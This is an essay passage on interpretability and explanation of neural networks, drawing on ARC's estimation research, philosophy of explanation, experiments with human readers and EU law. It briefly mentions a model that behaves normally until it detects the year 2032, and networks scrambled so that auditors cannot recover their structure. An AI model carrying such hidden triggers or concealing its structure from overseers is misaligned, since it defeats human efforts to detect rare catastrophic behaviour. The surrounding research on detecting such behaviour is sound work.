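| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial, with no adequate estimate |

In a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller. The 10-parameter network chooses between them by the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive coefficients that take different values in six regions of the possible inputs. In four regions, the choice is always right if the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients must be equal for the choice to be always right, but they are equal only to within about 1 part in 2,048. If a₀ were 1.0005 and a₁ were 1, for instance, the network would put 1 and 1.0002 in the wrong order but get almost every other pair right. ARC used the size of this gap to deduce an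 error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as precisely.

The 40 bits come from these checks:

- the signs of all 10 parameters (10 bits)
- whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size (4 bits)
- which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four regions (4 bits)
- the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the other two regions, at 11 bits each (22 bits)

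ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make those last pairs nearly equal. The analysis also let ARC build a perfect version by hand. Its two hidden units end up holding x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, with negative values replaced by 0, so the active unit shows which number is smaller.

Checking every region does not work for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the checks would soon require more bits than the weights contain. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling.

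In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what five of the 16 hidden units do. One holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. After the numbers 3, 1 and 5, they hold roughly 3 and 2. The other three help to track the largest number when one position is left out, which is useful because the second-largest number is the largest that remains once the maximum is left out. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden units that is 99 percent accurate.

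But most of the other 11 units have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to units in the handmade network. ARC also did not account for the errors in its approximations. Many researchers would present the five units as an explanation, but they do not meet ARC's standard, because nobody can deduce from them that the accuracy is about 95 percent rather than, say, 80.

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights many times and averaging the method's error over the altered networks.

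In a summer 2026 discussion, Christiano (*Returning to ARC*, 2026) wrote that explaining the AlgZoo networks would still be "a huge milestone". A commenter replied that their own tool had computed the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights, but the code was private. The reported accuracy, 0.953019, was identical to a figure from sampling. Sampling has random error, so an independent calculation would normally give a slightly different result. The exact match suggests that the tool may have sorted the errors in a sample into types without deducing how many there would be.

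### The matching sampling principle

Sampling is a demanding standard because its error shrinks predictably whatever the network is like, but it works badly for rare events. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how structure could help. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing it once would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

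ARC conjectures that explanations can always do at least as well as sampling. Its first version of this matching sampling principle states that every network design has an estimator G. For any weights θ, there is also an explanation π, not much longer than θ itself, such that for every error tolerance ε:

1. G takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the average squared error from that many random samples.
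3. G is mechanistic.

The principle is based on the idea that very unlikely behaviour must have a reason. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 for 49 percent of the possible input combinations, when a simple analysis predicts 50 percent. If the gap is too large to be chance, there must be structure behind it. Different gates may share inputs, as in the loan network, and the explanation can point this out. Or only the first ten inputs may matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify those ten inputs, and the estimator can check the combinations.

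### When the explanation contains the answer

ARC noticed that this first version has a loophole. The explanation can state the network's average output, and the estimator can return that value. This is self-explanation again, because the fact to be explained is one of the premises.

ARC's repair is to ask many questions instead of one. It divides the input into a context *c*, which sets the question, and a remainder *x*, over which the estimator has to average. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone picks *c* at random, and the second requirement becomes:

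average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ ε² · average over c of the variance of M(c, x)

Here M(c, x) is the network's output. For the loan network, *c* could be the applicant's income and postcode. "The network approves 6 of 16 applicants" no longer helps, because the approval rate is 50 percent for applicants with a high income and 25 percent for the rest. The rule "a job, and income or savings" is enough to answer both questions, and any others about approval rates.

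Hempel and Oppenheim tried to exclude self-explanation by restricting the logical form of the premises, but the 1961 theorems showed that their conditions could be circumvented. ARC doesn't restrict the form. An explanation may contain the answers to some questions, but it is too short to list them all if the questions far outnumber its symbols. This protection fails for the loan network, which is so small that a short table could list the approval rate for every combination of income and postcode.

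The principle is only that an explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore states a variant in which one program trains the network while another monitors the training and writes the explanation in a similar amount of time. Neither version requires the estimator to verify the explanation. Suppose the training program tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The second program can report the high average, but there may be no short proof of it from the weights. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) adds that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network were scrambled this way, an auditor who had only the weights could not recover the structure and would need a trustworthy record of the training.

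### Results for random networks

The principle has succeeded most clearly on random problems, where there is no learned structure to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes methods that are competitive with sampling on several such problems, such as estimating how often random inputs satisfy a random set of logical conditions.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks of fully connected layers, with random but known weights. The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. Their method starts from the mean and spread of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the mean of each unit and how pairs of units vary together, without ever running the network on an input. With more compute, it also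 tracks groups of three or four units. These summary numbers are called cumulants.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers of width *n*, the method reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof requires a small ε and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

They tested the method on ReLU networks 256 units wide. It outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once it tracked groups of four units. It was particularly good at rare events. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695, but the method's error stayed below 30 percent even for events 100 times rarer.

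Deep networks are still a problem. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd ran a contest to improve these estimates, and ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling. In the first main phase, which used networks with 32 layers, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, lists methods based on cumulants as "closed as a competitor". For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give those methods a better chance. The first phase does not refute the principle, which is only that a good estimator exists, but nobody had yet found one that beat sampling at that depth.

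Trained networks are harder still. The guarantees of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues apply only to random weights. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks that have one very wide hidden layer and train only the second set of weights. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case in which an explanation has to supply structure.

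Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that the explanation can be found with not much more effort than the phenomenon itself. ARC needs this second claim to be true to explain large models. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals don't include explanations that people can read.

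### What counts as mechanistic?

Without its third requirement, the matching sampling principle would be nearly trivial, because random sampling itself meets the other two on average. Yet ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", the term this requirement relies on.

The working rule of mechanistic estimation is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View* illustrates this with the task of estimating what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 100 random numbers and finds that 60 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 60 percent. A mechanistic estimator starts from 50 percent and treats each number as unrelated to the others, so the results change only its count for those 100 numbers, and its overall estimate stays almost exactly 50 percent.

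This estimator may choose at random which numbers to check. *Competing with sampling* had offered a simpler test, under which a method must avoid random sampling altogether. ARC described that test as not entirely correct, and a researcher who applied it would reject this estimator, which ARC accepts. As long as the term is undefined, nobody can prove or refute the principle as a whole, although researchers can still test whether a particular method beats sampling.

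### What counts as one bit?

Surprise accounting has a similar gap, because the number of bits depends on what else could have happened. ARC counts 1 bit for the circuit's final OR gate, assuming that the only alternative was an AND gate. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, and if all of them had been equally likely, the same observation would have counted as 4 bits.

The loan network's lending policy is another example. Without an explanation, the fact that all 16 decisions follow the policy carries 16 bits. The short proof in the previous section checked that none of the network's seven weights is negative and then ran four extreme cases. At 1 bit per check, this explanation carries 11 bits. But if the lender's software allows only positive weights, their signs are no surprise, and the same explanation of the same network carries only 4 bits.

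ARC has acknowledged that this choice of alternatives is somewhat arbitrary and is an obstacle to a formal theory. A reviewer given a score in bits should therefore ask for the list of checks and the alternatives assumed for each, and compare the score only with others that use the same assumptions.

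## Judging whether the explanation tells its reader anything

Proof length, fidelity and scores in bits don't depend on who reads the explanation. ARC's total for the TRUE-or-FALSE circuit is 23 bits whether the reader designs circuits or has never seen a logic gate. But most people who ask for an explanation want to learn something from it, and an applicant who receives the loan network's weights and a page of arithmetic may learn nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether that page fails to explain the decision or explains it without helping the applicant.

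### Explanation without understanding

Erasmus and colleagues think the page explains the decision. They start from two claims they find in recent philosophical accounts of understanding. The first is that a person must have an explanation of something to understand it. The second is that they must also meet a further condition, which depends partly on the person and which philosophers describe differently. Strevens says the person has to grasp a correct explanation, and he takes grasping to be a psychological state. Henk de Regt says the explanation has to rest on a theory the person finds intelligible, meaning that they can recognise its typical consequences without doing exact calculations.

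If both claims are right, understanding something requires being able to explain it, but people can explain things they don't understand. Students do this when they reproduce a derivation before it makes sense to them. Mathematicians are in a similar position when Lean has checked a proof but none of them can yet see why the theorem is true. The best argument for distinguishing explanation from understanding is that doing so shows what is wrong with the applicant's page. The derivation is sound, so someone has to make its reason for the approval easier to follow rather than look for another one.

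Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, reject the view that explanation is a relation between an explanans and an explanandum that either always holds or never does. They think this view is inadequate for automated decisions, which have to be explainable to the people involved. Pragmatists about explanation similarly argue that an explanation succeeds only if it suits its audience. Erasmus and colleagues reply that pragmatists accept the usual structure of explanans and explanandum and add the audience to it. A writer can choose an explanation to suit the reader without making the reader part of the definition of explanation.

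Both sides would tell the lender to rewrite the page, so the dispute has little effect on what a good writer does. It matters more when somebody has promised an explanation. A lender who sends only the weights has broken that promise under a pragmatic definition, but has kept it under the one Erasmus and colleagues prefer. Under their definition, a contract or law meant to ensure understanding must require it separately.

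### Turning one explanation into another

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. They classify interpretations by how the new explanation relates to the old, and the types can overlap. The loan network has an example of each:

| Type | Relation to the original explanation | Loan network |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The premises, the reasoning and the explanandum all change | Replace *b* and *c* with "steady job" and "savings" in every line, including the conclusion |
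| Partial | The explanandum stays the same | Derive the same approval from a job and savings instead of giving the whole trace |
| Local | The new explanation covers only some of the original facts | Among applicants with a job, the network approves those with income or savings |
| Global | The new explanation covers the full range of facts | The network approves applicants with a job and either income or savings |
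| Approximative | The new function gives similar outputs | "Approve if the applicant has a job", which matches 14 of 16 decisions |
| Isomorphic | The new form is exactly equivalent | The decision tree with four formulas, which gives every score exactly |

A partial interpretation can also keep the premises and change only the deduction. Proving that the network follows the lender's policy by checking the four extreme cases is easier to understand than checking all 16 scores, though both proofs start from the same weights. Erasmus and colleagues mention the four-colour theorem, whose proof relies on a computer because it has too many steps for a person to hold in mind. A shorter deduction of the same theorem would interpret that proof.

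An isomorphic interpretation may not help its reader. The decision tree with four formulas is exactly equivalent to the network, but most applicants would find it no easier to read. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that a person can understand one of two equivalent descriptions and not the other, just as someone can understand an English sentence but not its translation. They suggest that trees are popular in machine learning because people are used to tree-like structures. Approximate interpretations can also be hard to read, because trees that closely match useful networks tend to be very large.

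The classification therefore describes how an explanation was changed, but not whether the change helped. Erasmus and colleagues accept that nobody can judge whether an interpretation succeeds without first deciding which features of an explanation produce understanding.

### What the reader can do afterwards

Páez would judge an explanation by what people can do with it. He borrows an example from De Regt, in which a student knows that rising carbon dioxide causes global warming. The student can answer correctly in an exam, but doesn't understand the warming without some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. On this view, understanding is a skill. A person who understands a system can work out what would have happened in other circumstances and how to bring about a different result. Repairing the system, profiting from it or gaming it can also be signs of understanding.

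An applicant who understands the loan decision could therefore work out that losing their savings would have made no difference while they had a high income, but that losing their job would have led to a refusal. This account is attractive mainly because anyone can check such abilities without guessing what the applicant is thinking. It also allows different standards for different people, so an engineer who has to repair the network needs to know more than an applicant does.

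Choosing the test is difficult. Suppose a network refuses someone a loan, and they learn that having savings would have secured it. They save some money and get the loan. They have used the information successfully, but they may know nothing else about how the network works. Páez criticises methods that report only such changes, because they show people how to change an output but not why it changes. To be consistent, he needs a more demanding test than getting the loan, such as predicting decisions about other applicants.

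### Explanations for a program to use

The Alignment Research Center doesn't require its explanations to have human readers. It expects neural networks to contain mathematical structures too complex for anyone to understand fully. An explanation of such a network might be written in a formal language and be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would read it and use it to estimate, for example, how often the network will do something catastrophic.

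The best argument for this approach is that it aims to be complete. A researcher who understands most of a network may have missed the part that causes a rare disaster, whereas a program can take account of every part, including millions of details no researcher could remember.

Although ARC and Páez want explanations for very different readers, both judge an explanation by how well its reader can use it. Both also need to make sure that the explanation doesn't simply give the reader the answers. ARC fixes the explanation before somebody picks the questions at random. A lender testing an explanation on people can ask them about applicants who did not appear in it.

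People still need reasons they can understand when an explanation is written for a program. An engineer who acts on the program's estimate needs to understand why the method can be trusted. The estimate may be what someone needs to decide whether to release a model, but an applicant can't learn from it why they were refused, so it may be useless to them in deciding whether to appeal.

### Which virtues can be measured?

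Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare explanations by their explanatory virtues, properties that they regard as signs that an explanation is true. They give formulas for many of these. If E is an explanation, *x* is the data used to produce it and *x′* is new data, then:

- accuracy is P(x | E), the probability that the explanation gives to the original data
- fruitfulness is P(x′ | E), the probability that it gives to the new data
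- conciseness is the length of E in bits, given some background theory
- co-explanation is log[P(x | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · P(x₂ | E) · …)], which is high if the explanation connects observations that would otherwise look separate
- an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise log P(x | E) minus its complexity

They think the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. The computation trace does badly on all three.

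Researchers can measure accuracy and fruitfulness by running the network, provided they keep the new data separate. They can measure conciseness once they agree on a language and a background theory. Other kinds of simplicity are less settled. Counting the entities in an explanation depends on what counts as one entity, and no general method can find the shortest program that would generate the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the choice of simplicity measure an open question. Whether an explanation appeals to general laws is a matter of judgement, for which they offer a three-grade rubric.

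A formula named after an explanatory virtue doesn't always measure that virtue. Suppose the explanation is only that the loan network makes the same decision for all eight applicants without a job, with no indication of whether it approves or refuses them. Each refusal then has a probability of 1/2, and so do all eight together. That is 128 times the 1/256 probability of eight refusals if the decisions were independent, so the explanation scores log₂(128) = 7 bits of co-explanation. The exact rule gives every refusal a probability of 1, so it scores 0 bits, the same as a list of the decisions. The vaguer explanation scores higher even though the exact rule connects the cases at least as well.

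An explanation's hard-to-vary score depends on what is being explained. Changing the postcode weight from 0.2 to 0.3 raises applicant (1,1,1,1)'s score from 1.7 to 1.8 but changes none of the 16 decisions. The weight is therefore hard to vary when explaining the applicant's score, but not when explaining the decisions.

The background theory is the only part of these formulas that depends on the reader. An engineer already knows what ReLU means, so an explanation that uses the term is short for the engineer and long for an applicant who needs a definition. Using the applicant's knowledge as the background could therefore change which of two explanations counts as more concise. But a virtue in this framework is a sign of truth, and an explanation can be true and concise even if the person who has to use it can't understand it.

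### Predictions that rivals don't share

Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that an explanation should be fruitful in the sense of predicting something that its rivals do not, so that a test can count against it. Otherwise it may be a "just so story", a plausible account that someone could have adapted to any result. They focus mainly on explanations of the world that scientists draw from a model, for instance when software highlights the features that led a network to label tissue as a tumour.

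They use scurvy to show what a good explanation adds. The British navy gave its sailors a daily ration of lemons from 1797, after a trial showed that lemons worked. The remedy then failed unpredictably for more than a century, partly because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C explained these failures, which the claim "citrus juice cures scurvy" could not, and it led to a cheap synthetic remedy.

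Boge and Mosig measure how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E with a formula by Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger, in which every probability also takes past evidence into account:

power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

The score runs from −1, meaning that H would have explained the absence of the evidence, to 1, meaning that H explains the evidence perfectly.

We can apply this to two rules for the loan network. One approves applicants with a job and either income or savings, and the other approves those with a job and either income or the postcode. The rules agree on applicants who have both savings and the postcode, or neither, but they disagree about applicant (0,1,1,0), who has a job and savings but neither the income nor the postcode. The network approves this applicant, so if these rules are the only candidates, the savings rule has a power of 1 for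 this result and the postcode rule has a power of −1.

A test like this can establish which rule describes the network's decisions. Finding out whether the rule helps an applicant or a loan officer requires separate experiments with people.

### Experiments with readers

Few controlled experiments have tested explanations derived by logic. More have tested rules, with mixed results. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports one of the larger comparisons, with 340 participants and 27,600 trials. Small neural networks classified wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes of each. Participants received an approximation of the network as a list of weights, a decision tree, or a mixture of both. They then predicted the network's answer or changed one attribute to try to alter it.

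Weights helped most with the wines, whose attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, whose attributes had nonlinear effects. Participants' predictions were significantly less accurate when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them. Whichever explanation they had, participants were worse at changing an answer than at predicting one. This matters for Páez's account because knowing how to bring about a different result is one of the abilities he associates with understanding.

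Rawshan and colleagues also found that earlier research did not consistently favour rules or weights. In one study, rules made people's predictions more precise and took less effort to use, while weights did better in a broader study. Páez describes a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which rules helped people identify the factor that had decided a system's advice, but did not help them predict its advice in new situations. Similarly, an applicant could repeat the reason for a refusal without being able to predict how the system would decide a different application.

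Even a perfectly correct explanation may not be enough. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, divided 200 people into four groups and showed them graphs of artificial data that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Highlighting marked the part of each graph that had supposedly determined the class. Depending on the group, the highlighting overlapped with 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of the correct region. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

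Participants predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 percent overlap than at 100 percent, but no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Even with completely correct highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some participants who made accurate predictions described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own experience tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was completely correct, so readers' satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation works.

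These explanations were highlighted regions, not rules or proofs, but the result is relevant to anyone who reports fidelity. Only a test on readers can show whether raising a rule's agreement with the network from 85 to 100 percent improves what they can do.

Explanations in ordinary language have produced larger gains. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 to 18 times as high with explanations from the paper's own method as with two other types of explanation or no explanation. The experiment found no significant difference between the method's explanations and those written by human experts, though this doesn't prove that the two were equally good.

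A reader who can predict a model's output may still not notice when it is wrong. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based and example-based explanations often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, even incorrect ones. A loan officer who reads "approved because of a steady job and savings" could make this mistake. The explanation correctly states what was enough for the network to approve the loan, but the officer could take it as evidence that the applicant will repay.

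Whether an explanation improves decisions also depends on what people can do without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation by its value for a particular decision and applies this measure to two earlier studies. In a deception-detection task, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. But the tasks differed substantially in how much the explanations could improve on people's unaided decisions. The paper recommends first testing some participants without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

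None of these experiments tested computation traces, minimal sufficient sets or compact proofs. A lender who wants to know whether such explanations work could give separate groups of loan officers the trace, the pair "job and savings", the full rule or only the decision, then ask each group to predict decisions about new applicants. An officer who had noticed only the job would predict most decisions correctly, so the most informative cases are applicants with a job but no high income, whose savings decide the outcome. The lender should also include approved loans that were never repaid, to see whether the explanation makes officers less likely to question a bad decision.

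### What European law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on how much a company must tell a person about an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

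The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step. A computation trace for a large network is such a description. It may count as an explanation under Erasmus and colleagues' account, but it doesn't give the customer the information the law entitles them to.

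The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the refused applicant (0,1,0,1), the lender could write, "With a high income or savings, you would have been approved." This contrastive explanation reveals none of the weights. To show how it used the applicant's data, the lender might add that the postcode affected the score but could not have changed the decision. If a company believes that the required information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

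Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of a decision when an organisation used the system's output to make it, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it is most useful when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score.

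Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. Anyone who wants to rely on Article 86 will therefore need to check the amended timetable.
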